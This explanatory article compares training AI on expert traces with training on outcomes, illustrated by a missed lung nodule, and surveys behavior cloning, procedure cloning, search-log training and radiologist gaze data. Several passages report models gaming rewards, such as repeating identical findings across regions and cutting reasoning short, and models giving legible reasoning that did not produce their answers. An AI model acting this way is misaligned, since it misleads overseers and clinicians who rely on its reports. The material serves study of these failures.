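# Imitating expert search procedures versus optimizing for outcomes in high-stakes AI

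## Expert traces, judged steps and final results as training signals

Imitating expert search procedures and optimizing for outcomes are two ways to train an AI system to do skilled work. In the first, developers record how experts do a task, such as where a radiologist looks on an X-ray or which moves a chess player considers, and train the system to do it the same way. In the second, they give the system feedback only on its final result and let it find its own method. Many systems combine the two, and some popular methods that resemble one or the other are neither. The choice affects how capable a system can become and whether a specialist can follow what it did and spot where it went wrong. That second effect matters most in fields like medicine, where a single mistake can do lasting harm.

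An *expert trace* is a record of the steps an expert took, such as eye movements or the lines of a worked solution. *Imitation* means training a system to reproduce those steps. *Outcome training* uses only whether the final result was successful, or how good it was. *Process supervision* falls between the two and uses judgments of individual steps, often ones the system generated itself.

### One X-ray, four training signals

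In an invented case, a family doctor sends a 61-year-old former smoker for a chest X-ray. The image shows a nodule, a small shadow less than 30 mm across, in the upper right lung, half hidden by a rib. The radiologist's eyes run down the windpipe, cross the left lung, reach the right, rest on the shadow for about three seconds and move on to the heart. The report mentions old scarring but no suspicious nodule. Eight months later the patient is coughing blood, and a biopsy (a laboratory examination of a tissue sample) finds cancer.

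Misses like this are common. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early experiment in which Kundel and Nodine sorted radiologists' errors in nodule searches by where and how long they had looked. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In about 25%, the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, and in the other 45%, the radiologist looked for longer and still got it wrong. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, radiologists who looked at a nodule but missed it had looked at it for 3.1 seconds on average.

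Developers could draw four different lessons from this one patient.

| Signal | What it holds in this case | What a system would learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trace | The radiologist's gaze, in order, with three seconds on the nodule | To look there for three seconds and move on |
| Judged steps | A grader's verdict on each line of the system's own reading | To write lines the grader accepts |
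| Expert's label | "No suspicious nodule" | To call this shadow harmless |
| Later result | Cancer on biopsy | To call this shadow cancer, by whatever route |

The trace consists of fixations, the moments when gaze settles on one spot between fast jumps. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a camera that sampled the eye 1,000 times a second to record five radiologists' fixations as they dictated reports. Each spoken word therefore has a time and a place on the image.

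Judging steps requires the system to write out its reading. Suppose it writes that the windpipe is central, that there is a 12 mm shadow in the upper right lung, that the shadow has a smooth edge and must therefore be a scar, and that the patient needs no follow-up. A careful grader accepts the first two statements and rejects the third, because a smooth edge does not rule out cancer. The system gets credit for finding the nodule but not for concluding that it is a scar. Neither the label nor the biopsy shows which steps were sound. But if the grader is the same radiologist who dismissed the shadow, they will accept the third statement too.

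The biopsy, by contrast, correctly identifies the cancer but doesn't show how anyone could have seen it on the film. A system that learns from it may pick up a real feature of early tumors or a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, if most of the cancer cases came from one hospital, the system could learn to predict cancer from that hospital's mark in the corner of the film.

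### How a system learns from a score

Training a neural network means gradually adjusting its numerical weights to improve a score. In imitation, the score measures how well the system predicts the expert. At each point in the trace, the system assigns probabilities to the possible next steps, and training raises the probability of the step the expert took. It does this by minimizing the sum of −log *p* over all steps, where *p* is the probability the system gave the expert's step. With natural logarithms, a step rated 50% likely adds 0.69 to the sum, and one rated 90% likely adds 0.11. The sum doesn't include the biopsy result, so a system could score very well by matching the radiologist who missed the cancer, and miss it every time too.

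In *reinforcement learning*, the system makes several attempts without an example to copy, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained partly this way at NVIDIA. The model wrote 16 readings of each X-ray, each ending in a list of abnormalities. The main reward was the number of items shared by the model's list and a reference list, divided by the number of different items on either list. If the reference has a lung lesion and an enlarged heart, and the model lists a lung lesion and fluid around the lung, the reward is one third. Training then raised or lowered each reading's probability according to its reward minus the average of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.

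The reference in this procedure can come from different sources, such as a biopsy or a radiologist's opinion. Outcome training does not require reinforcement learning. An ordinary image classifier trained with biopsy results as its labels also learns from outcomes.

Experts cannot score millions of attempts by hand, so developers often collect a smaller number of judgments and train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model scores attempts during training or picks the best of several finished answers. A system trained this way will drift toward whatever the reward model overrates.

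With language models, the steps are usually text. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called its *chain of thought*. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as words, can write one about an X-ray.

### Copying steps, approving steps and copying conclusions

Researchers describe quite different training methods as teaching a model to reason like a doctor. Three of them are easy to confuse.

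One training signal is an expert's steps, which the model learns to copy. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, trained a model to attend to the parts of the image that radiologists had looked at, in the same order. Myronenko and colleagues also began with imitation. They had only 100 cases in which radiologists had explained their thinking aloud, which was too few, so they had a language model rewrite about 100,000 ordinary hospital reports in the same style and trained on those. The rewritten reports have the form of expert traces, but radiologists never had most of the thoughts in them.

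Another approach is to reward steps that an expert would approve of. The system proposes its own steps and need not follow anyone's order. Part of the reward for *ChestX-Reasoner*, a 2025 model, was the proportion of its stated observations that agreed with the radiologist's report. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) goes further. Its model goes through the chest region by region, drawing a box around each and describing what is there. The model earns reward for how well the box overlaps the correct one, and for the description only if the overlap passes a threshold.

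Musinguzi and colleagues then compared three versions on a measure of how well the findings in the final report match those in the radiologist's. Rewarding only the final report gave 21.0 out of 100, rewarding only the steps gave 23.2, and rewarding both gave 27.9. The same measure formed part of the step reward, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to score well on that measure. Models can also exploit step rewards. When the team rewarded only the boxes, the model located regions correctly and then repeated identical findings across them. Software judged these lines by comparing them with phrases from existing reports, and no radiologist judged them individually.

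The third method is to copy only an expert's conclusions, as in the second stage of Myronenko and colleagues' training. The reference lists came from software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports. The paper calls the resulting rewards "verifiable", and a computer can check the match, but this verifies only agreement with a report.

This rewards the outcome rather than imitation of a procedure, because two readings with the same final list earn the same credit for correctness however they got there. Once the model's list was right, it began cutting its reasoning short, skipping the airways and bones that a radiologist would check, and the team had to add a penalty for readings under 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). The penalty makes the readings longer but does not test whether the extra text is true.

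Training on experts' reports is also not training on a true outcome. Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, checked 5,722 chest X-rays from Sheffield in England against later diagnoses of lung cancer by the hospital's specialist team. Radiologists had flagged 61 of the 92 cancers in their reports, along with 110 X-rays where the team diagnosed no cancer. A system that copied these reports perfectly would repeat the 31 misses and 110 false alarms, and training would penalize it for correcting any of them.

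Using labels from several experts has limited benefit. Veasey, Broadhead and colleagues (2020), in *Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction From Longitudinal CT Scans*, point out that a widely used collection of CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) labels nodules by radiologists' suspicion on a scale of 1 to 5, without biopsy confirmation. They show three nodules that two radiologists scored 4 or 5 and two others scored 1. Averaging those scores gives a number near the middle of the scale, which matches none of the radiologists' opinions and may be far from the truth. For their study, they assembled 207 nodules that biopsy had confirmed as cancer, choosing patients whose first scan had not prompted a biopsy. A system trained on the decisions made at the time of those first scans would have learned not to biopsy these cancers.

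Outcomes also have gaps as training signals. Doctors rarely biopsy a nodule that looks harmless, so the benign labels for 650 nodules in the same study were based on three clear annual screenings instead. In Sheffield, a radiologist who re-examined the X-rays from the 92 cancer cases could find the abnormality on only 75. A system trained on the other 17 would be learning to detect something that may not appear in the image.

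### From process-based to outcome-based systems

Ought, the research organization that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, introduced a widely cited classification in its 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. The essay places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In process-based systems, people break the task into parts that humans can understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. Developers optimize outcome-based systems end to end on final results. Ought favors the process-based end of the spectrum.

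Question-answering systems can be outcome-based, process-based or mixed. An outcome-based design is a single network that maps questions to answers. A process-based design splits the job among separate networks: one turns the question into web searches, another pulls relevant extracts from the results, and another condenses a long answer into a short one. Each learns from human demonstrations or feedback on its own part. A mixed design keeps the separate parts but trains the query-writing network to produce whatever searches lead to highly rated final answers, even if no person would search that way. Ought gives WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, as an example. A search engine can also be mixed, with people choosing the considerations, such as the author's expertise, and user ratings determining how much each one counts.

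The spectrum sorts systems by whether the steps or the result is judged. It does not consider who or what does the judging, which matters as much for the nodule. The radiologist's label and the biopsy both belong at the outcome end because they concern the final answer, although the label is an opinion and the biopsy result is a fact about the patient. Papers on medical AI also classify signals this way. *CX-Mind* (2025), which presents another chest X-ray model, uses the term "outcome (answer) rewards". The process end likewise groups demonstrations with feedback, so it includes both copying a radiologist's gaze and approving a system's own steps.

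Outside medicine, the two questions are easier to separate. MuZero, Ought's example of an outcome-based system, learned Go and chess without human games, and the rules determine who won. In mathematics, a *proof checker*, a program such as Lean, verifies each step of a formally written proof without relying on an expert's taste.

### When a single decision matters

In *low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines the opposite of a high-stakes situation. Stakes are low when no small number of decisions matters much, and only average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain is important. The system may do badly for a while when conditions change, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

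Christiano also gives a formal version. Let *T* be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one decision can change the total value, and *k* the number of decisions made before training can take a result into account. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within a constant times ρ*k*√*T*. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks as *T* grows. With 100 times as many decisions, the bound on the total rises only tenfold, so the average bound falls to a tenth. For neural networks, this goal is supported by informal arguments but has not been proved. The bound also means little unless ρ*k*, the damage a system can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake.

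A use is *high-stakes* when a single error can do serious harm that later correction cannot undo. The nodule case meets this definition because ρ is the patient's life, and the software keeps reading other people's X-rays during the eight-month delay. Retraining on the biopsy may help the next patient, but it cannot undo the harm to this one. Stakes depend on the use rather than the model, so the same software could be close to low-stakes if it only sorted the queue and a radiologist still read every image that day.

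The distinction determines which safety arguments apply. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe. It assumes a setting where only many bad actions could cause an unacceptable outcome, and concedes that the argument fails by definition where stakes are high. Even when stakes are low, Christiano warns, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

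### Ability, readable steps and caught errors

A training method's *capability ceiling* is the highest level of performance it can reach, if it has a limit. A system that perfectly imitates one radiologist also misses what that radiologist misses. But a system that learns from hundreds of experts may surpass them by averaging out their individual errors.

*Legibility* is how easily a qualified reviewer can follow the steps a system presents. *Faithfulness* is whether those steps produced the answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0 to 4. Under their rules, a chain of thought can count as legible even if it is confused or uninformative about the final output. They argue that faithfulness cannot be measured directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process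 of reasoning.

Medical models can give reasoning that a reader can follow but that didn't produce their answer. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that leading vision-language models can score well on benchmarks without any image. Suppose such a model is given an X-ray, describes a 12 mm shadow in the upper right lung and picks the correct diagnosis, but would have picked the same one from the wording of the question alone. A radiologist could follow every line of the reasoning, even though the model didn't use it to reach the diagnosis.

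Researchers can test indirectly whether a model relies on its written reasoning. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) builds on Lanham and colleagues' method of altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on the text. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because a model may defer to whatever text it receives.

*Error detectability* is the probability that a reviewer notices an error when there is one. It is separate from accuracy, and the share of cases in which an error slips through is the error rate times one minus the detectability. A system that errs in 10% of cases, with reviewers who notice 90% of the errors, lets errors through in 1% of cases, while a system that errs in only 2% of cases, with reviewers who notice 30% of the errors, lets them through in 1.4%. Reviewers' confidence does not measure detectability.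 When Myronenko and colleagues had two radiologists read ten cases with and without the model's help, the radiologists reported more confidence when they saw its full reasoning than when they saw only its list of findings. Legible reasoning could raise confidence in wrong readings as well as right ones.

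## How an expert's search procedure is copied

The simplest form of imitation is *behavior cloning*. Developers record an expert at work and cut the recording into pairs, each consisting of a state (what the system would be able to observe at that moment) and the action the expert took in it. From these pairs the system learns a *policy*, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every state. For a policy π, the sum of −log probabilities that imitation minimizes is

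Σ −log π(*a* | *s*)

over all recorded states *s* and actions *a*. Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that language models learn to predict text with this same objective. In that sense, a model trained on human writing is a clone of the writers.

The objective counts each action that differs from the expert's, regardless of how much harm the action does or whether the system could recover from it.

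### How small errors add up

A cloned policy's actions affect what it observes next. Suppose developers clone a careful driver whose recordings show the car in the middle of its lane, never on the shoulder. If the policy drifts onto the shoulder, it has no examples to imitate there, so it is likely to make another mistake and end up somewhere even less familiar.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell on how much worse than the expert an imitating policy can perform. If the policy's average error rate is ε in the states the expert visits, and the task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to ε*T*².

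With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 50, a policy that has an independent 1% chance of error at each step has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of making at least one error. If it recovers immediately from each error, it gets half a step wrong per run on average. If an error ruins that step and all later ones, the average is about 11 steps. The worst-case bound is 0.01 × 50² = 25 steps, half the task. A policy reaches this bound if it has a 50% chance of error on the first step and none on the other 49, which also averages 1%, and a wrong first step ruins the whole run. Policies with the same low error rate on an expert's recordings can therefore perform very differently in use.

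Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers train a policy on the expert's recordings, let it run, and ask the expert what they would have done in each state it reached. An expert driver, for example, now has to explain how to steer back from the shoulder if the policy drifted there. The developers add the answers to the data, retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat.

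Apart from a constant, the extra cost is then at most *uT*ε. Here ε is the error rate in states the learner reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With *u* = 2, the example gives 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1 instead of 25. But if nobody can undo a wrong action, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. This is most likely in high-stakes uses. DAgger also takes a lot of the expert's time, and it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine note in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019).

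The ε*T*² bound became a standard argument for methods that keep asking the expert. Foster and colleagues showed that it is weaker than it looked. They bound the loss by *R*, the most reward a run can earn in total, times the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the run (the 39% in the example). They then prove that the number of recordings needed to make that chance small doesn't have to grow with *T*. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the loss is at most

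8*R* · log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

with probability 1 − δ, where *n* is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. *T* does not appear in the formula.

Under some assumptions, the loss can still grow with the number of steps, *T*. If every step can earn reward, the total possible reward, *R*, grows with *T*, and so does the loss. Learning a separate policy for each step, instead of using one network for all steps, adds another factor of *T*. If the expert sometimes chooses at random and the task rewards every step, the number of recordings needed can grow with *T*², even if the expert answers questions during training. The proof also assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. If none does, the mismatch can also be multiplied by *T*, depending on how it is measured.

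Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the loss didn't grow noticeably as runs got longer. It did grow when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, because longer sequences require a more complex policy. In each test the expert was itself a neural network and the learner had the same architecture, so the learner could match the expert exactly, which can't be assumed when the expert is a radiologist.

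### Copying the search as well as the action

Behavior cloning keeps the expert's action and discards the computation behind it. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) proposed keeping both. In *procedure cloning*, each training example has a state *s*, the intermediate results *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₗ of the expert's computation, and the final action *a*. The system learns to predict each intermediate result from the ones before it, and then the action from all of them. The training score is the same sum of −log probabilities as in behavior cloning, with extra terms for the intermediate results.

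The clearest test in "Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning" used mazes. The expert was breadth-first search, which spreads out from a starting square one ring at a time until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back. The researchers saved a snapshot of the map at each step of the search and trained a network to predict the next snapshot from the current one. In a new maze, the network generates snapshots until the route back reaches the starting square, then makes the move marked there.

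Plain behavior cloning solved nearly all of its training mazes but none of the new ones on a 32 × 32 grid, while procedure cloning solved 100% of the new mazes. Another version learned to predict the snapshots as a side task but didn't use them to choose the move. That helped in smaller mazes but not in the large ones, which suggests the benefit comes from making the action depend on the search. Procedure cloning had a smaller advantage when two simulated robot arms swept particles into bowls, scoring 83.9% against 78.2% for the best earlier method. All the training was by imitation, with no reward for reaching the goal.

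Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, copied a more efficient algorithm, A-star, and then added training on results. A-star keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored. It always explores the one with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. The team logged every step as text, with both costs, and put the finished plan at the end. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to write the whole log for a new puzzle. They compared it with transformers that learned to write only the plan. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one bad push can make it unsolvable, the results on 200 new puzzles were:

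| Model size (parameters) | Training text | Solved with an optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Plan only | 86.8% |
| 45 million | Search log and plan | 90.8% |
| 45 million | The same, then three rounds of selected shorter logs | 93.7% |
| 175 million | Plan only | 90.0% |
| 175 million | Search log and plan | 93.2% |
| 757 million | Plan only | 92.2% |

The margins of error are as large as 1.6 points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. Copying the search made a bigger difference in mazes when training examples were scarce. With 100,000 examples or fewer, the plan-only models did much worse, even though their outputs were about a tenth as long and so gave them fewer chances to make a mistake.

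For each training puzzle, the model wrote 32 logs, and the team kept the shortest one if it ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original. They trained the model on these logs and repeated the process. They selected logs by their result and length, not by their resemblance to A-star's. After three rounds, the model, named Searchformer, used 26.8% fewer search steps than the team's A-star program on the puzzles it solved optimally. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came in the first round, and the later rounds mainly shortened the search. By then the logs no longer copied A-star's procedure, although they still used its notation.

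### Leaving the mistakes in

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) copied searchers that often failed. Their task was Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A clean way to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. In one of their search logs for this problem, the searcher tries 31 operations, including many dead ends, before finding a different solution: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, 30 − 12 = 18.

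Researchers wrote 12 simple search programs and recorded their searches on 500,000 problems. Only 57% of the searches reached the target. The researchers trained one model on the full search logs, including every wrong turn and backtrack, and another on a clean solution to each problem. The model trained on logs solved 51.27% of new problems, while the one trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%, even though it had seen far more correct answers.

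After imitation alone, the model was slightly less accurate than the average of the 12 programs it had learned from, which had the advantage of doing their arithmetic in ordinary code. The team then tried two forms of outcome training. In one, the model attempted the training problems and learned from its own correct attempts, which added about 5 percentage points after three rounds. The other was reinforcement learning with a reward for correct and short searches, which added about 6.

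The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training problems that had gone unsolved when the team made the logs, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 programs could solve. As with Searchformer, outcome training improved on the copied search by changing it. Both models visited more of the positions favored by one of the two rules of thumb in the original programs, and the searches of the model trained with reinforcement learning differed more from the programs' searches overall.

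A model that learns only from its own successful searches learns nothing from the hardest problems, because it never solves them. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) addresses this by inserting the steps of a known solution into one of the model's failed searches. The model then trains on examples in which the correct step follows the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

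In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues applied the approach to board games, including chess. Their model had already learned to estimate the value of each legal move from positions scored by Stockfish, a strong chess program. They then trained it to write a search tree containing a few promising moves, the best replies to each, and a final move chosen on the assumption that the opponent will reply well. Stockfish also scored the positions in the training trees. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look, and the model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions.

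The model played better when it wrote out a search tree before choosing a move than when it chose without one, and larger trees improved its play further. In one position its first choice was a move to d6, but after looking one step further along three lines it found a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model was trained to predict text annotated by Stockfish. Because it received no reward for winning and the search examples did not include the quickest wins, it sometimes shuffled its pieces aimlessly in positions it had already won, and the team had to stop games once one side was far ahead.

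### Learning to search from actions alone

These methods all need a record of the search. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, had only ordinary demonstrations, in which a person steers a simulated robot arm and the computer records the camera images and movements. Their system, SAILOR, learns to search anyway. It has three main parts:

- a cloned policy, which proposes the next eight movements;
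- a world model, which predicts what would happen after a given series of movements;
- a reward model, which learns to tell states in the demonstrations from states in the robot's own attempts, and scores a predicted state higher the more it looks like the expert's.

Before each movement, SAILOR generates many variations on the cloned policy's plan, predicts where each would lead and scores the results. It carries out only the first movement of the best plan and then plans again. If the gripper has just missed a handle, the demonstrations may not show what to do, but SAILOR can search for movements that lead back to a state an expert would have been in. SAILOR also periodically trains the policy on the corrected plans.

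SAILOR beat plain cloning from the same demonstrations on all 12 tasks the team tried. On the tasks where the team tested cloning with more demonstrations, it stopped improving after about 100, and with 200, about ten times as many as SAILOR had, it was still behind. SAILOR also didn't seem to exploit flaws in its reward model, since considering eight times as many plans as in training did not lower its success rate. But SAILOR requires the robot to make its own attempts and fail at some of them, which does little harm in a simulator and may be unacceptable elsewhere.

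SAILOR still learns by imitation, since nobody tells it whether it completed the task. But it imitates the states the expert reached rather than how the expert decided what to do. SAILOR compares hundreds of eight-step plans, which the person steering the robot arm did not do, so a reviewer would learn nothing about the expert's search by inspecting SAILOR's.

### What a recording of a person leaves out

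Procedure cloning, Searchformer, Stream of Search and the chess model all copied searches run by programs, which can log every step they take. Human experts can't do this, because with practice they stop noticing much of what they do. When they explain a decision, they may skip steps or give reasons that occurred to them only afterwards. For example, the record of the radiologist looking at the nodule for three seconds and moving on doesn't include the judgment the radiologist made.

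A published proof or a model answer in a textbook usually gives the route that worked and leaves out the attempts that didn't, so it is more like Gandhi and colleagues' clean solutions than their search logs. In Countdown, training on the clean solutions gave half the success rate of training on the logs. The loss may be smaller in other tasks, but anyone who trains a model on experts' finished work to copy their reasoning should expect some.

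One way to copy an expert's search procedure is to ask the expert to think aloud. Yang and colleagues suggest this for human demonstrators, and *Thought Cloning* (2023) trains a system to produce a person's thoughts along with their actions. The system did better than behavior cloning in a simulated world, and stopping it when its stated thoughts were dangerous prevented nearly all unsafe behavior. However, the thoughts in the experiment were synthetic, and records of real ones are scarce, as the NVIDIA team found with its chest X-ray model.

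Yang and colleagues cloned a search that played small Atari-style games. The full search was too complex to record, so they kept only the final planned sequence of moves and the target position. Training on this partial record still beat plain cloning. They list having to choose what to keep as a limitation, since each new field may take some trial and error.

Experts may also know things the learner doesn't. A radiologist might go back to one corner of an X-ray because of something in the patient's previous scan. A system that is given only today's image can't connect the second look to its cause, so it can learn at most how often radiologists take one. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem in the sweeping task, where the scripted expert knew the exact positions of the objects and the learner had only camera images. They trained the learner to estimate the point the expert was heading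 for before it chose a movement. This works if the image contains enough information to make the estimate, so it wouldn't help when the reason for a second look is in a previous scan.

### Learning the wrong reason for an action

De Haan and colleagues showed that a learner can perform worse when it is given everything the expert could see, or more. In their example, two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets a view of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same view with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, it doesn't brake, because the light only comes on once the brake has been applied.

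*Causal confusion* occurs when a policy relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's action as if it caused that action. This resembles a shortcut in an image classifier, but a system that acts has the additional problem that its earlier actions affect its later inputs, and in an expert's recordings the previous action is often an excellent predictor of the next one.

Testing a policy on held-out demonstrations can miss the fault or even give a better score to a policy that has it. De Haan and colleagues cite another team's results from a realistic driving game, which compared a policy that could see the car's recent path with one that could not. The policy that could see the path predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when the two drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions.

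One solution is to train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset it should use. Developers can ask the expert about the states where the subsets disagree most, which took far fewer questions than DAgger. Or they can run the network with different subsets and see which earns the most reward. Both methods need information that is not in the recordings, and the second is a form of outcome training.

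The problem has since appeared in many forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that learn to repeat their previous action. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), driving policies that can see their own speed learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot policies tie their movements to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed either its own fix or the general but burdensome remedy of asking the expert during training. Nobody has shown that a fix for one case works in another. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to try to direct the learner to what matters, and it also improved an earlier method that hides random objects from the learner during training.

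## Training image readers on radiologists' eye movements

Eye tracking records where experts look without requiring them to explain or remember it. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. Their memories were no better than their guesses about where someone else might have looked. A developer who wants a record of a radiologist's search therefore needs an eye tracker, though the tracker captures only part of the search.

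### How radiologists search an image

Experts seem to take in the whole image at a glance, then move their eyes to suspicious places to check them. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2016), a review of 22 articles, cites experiments in which expert radiologists could pick out abnormal images within about a quarter of a second, roughly the length of one fixation. Psychologists still disagree about how much the first glance contributes. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2017) discusses a study that seems to contradict the claim that it helps, and suggests that experts go on processing the image as a whole after the first glance.

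On chest X-rays, experts tend to look at an abnormality within about three seconds. Novices typically take 1.5 to 2 times as long, and up to 4.5 times as long if the abnormality is subtle or the second one in the image. One reason may be that novices look at conspicuous but irrelevant structures, such as the heart when the task is to find lung nodules, according to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*.

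Experts also often look at less of the image, although studies of CT scans have linked wider coverage to better performance. Wu and Wolfe compare this to looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen, where it makes little sense to start with the floor. They cite a CT study in which radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average. This was efficient because that tissue contained 75% of the nodules, but it left out the other quarter.

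Radiologists can look at an abnormality and still not report it. In Kundel and Nodine's experiment, radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed, and *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* cites a study in which the figure was about 90%. The same review criticizes using a single cutoff for viewing time, such as 600 milliseconds, to distinguish abnormalities that radiologists failed to recognize from those they recognized but dismissed, because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others.

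### Turning gaze into a training signal

Many of these systems use REFLACX, the dataset of five radiologists' eye movements and dictated reports. It has 3,032 recordings covering 2,616 chest X-rays, and most of the X-rays have only one radiologist's reading. The radiologists also drew ellipses around the abnormalities they found.

Lee and colleagues used REFLACX to train GazeX, their model that copies radiologists' viewing order. They prepared the recordings in four steps:

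1. For each abnormality the radiologist mentions, software collects the fixations from the previous 2.5 seconds, because people tend to look at something just before they name it.
2. It turns each fixation into a blurred spot and adds the spots together to make a heat map for that finding.
3. A clustering algorithm groups nearby points and discards isolated ones. Each cluster gets a center and a box around its most intense part.
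4. The software lays the clusters over the X-ray in the order the radiologist viewed them, as frames of a short video, and adds a frame showing all of them. A finding with three clusters produces four frames.

Developers can give the radiologist's gaze to the model as an extra input, but then someone has to look at every new image before the model can read it. They can also use the gaze to hide the parts of the image that the radiologist ignored, or train the model to reproduce it, which is imitation in the strict sense. The model in *Eyes on the Image* (2025), for example, produces a 14 × 14 map of where it is attending, and training penalizes differences between this map and the radiologist's heat map. The penalty is adjusted for how dense and scattered the fixations are, so that noisy recordings count for less. GazeX has to reproduce the order of the fixations as well as their locations.

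The first of the four steps is the least reliable. Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, tested how often the gaze heat map for a finding peaks inside the ellipse marking that finding. When the heat map used gaze from 1.5 seconds before the relevant sentence until its end, the peak fell inside the ellipse in 62% of 987 cases. Guessing each finding's usual location without gaze data was right in 50%. Combining gaze from that window with the usual location and words like "left" and "upper" raised accuracy to 79%, and a small network that learned which fixations to rely on reached 82.5%.

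In 99.5% of the cases, the radiologist looked inside the ellipse at least once, so the recordings nearly always contain the right place, but it is hard to pick out from a median of 114 fixations. The better methods for finding it were trained on ellipses that radiologists had drawn by hand, and a developer who has those could train an image model on them directly.

### GazeX

GazeX has 2 billion parameters and started as Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model. Lee and colleagues trained it on 2,442 of the REFLACX recordings and kept 590 for testing. The full set of gaze videos has more than 30,000 frames. The model learned to locate the gaze clusters for a finding, to follow the radiologist's path through them, and to put shuffled frames back in order.

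The team compared the five radiologists' paths on 41 X-rays that all of them had read. The average correlation was 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical, where 1 would mean the paths moved in step and 0 that they were unrelated. The agreement between GazeX and the radiologists was 0.62 horizontally and 0.65 vertically when the model named its own findings, and 0.62 for both when it was given the radiologists' findings.

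GazeX's correlations with radiologists can't be compared with the radiologists' lower correlations with each other, because the first are Pearson correlations between whole gaze paths and the second are intraclass correlations between the centers of clusters. Heat maps built from the clusters allow a more direct comparison. On heat map similarity, the radiologists averaged over 0.90 with each other, and GazeX scored 0.89 with two of them. Some of that similarity must come from everyone looking mostly at the lungs and heart. The same five radiologists supplied the training recordings, so the test doesn't show how well GazeX would match a radiologist whose recordings it wasn't trained on.

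The gaze training did have an effect. Lee and colleagues also trained plain Qwen2-VL to draw the boxes around gaze clusters, and its correlations with the radiologists' cluster centers were 0.44 and 0.37 in the two directions, compared with 0.63 in both for GazeX. Removing any one of the three training exercises made the model worse at identifying findings, and removing the path-following or the reordering exercise hurt performance most. But because each test removed a whole exercise, these results don't establish that the radiologists' order was what helped. Extra practice with some other order might have helped too.

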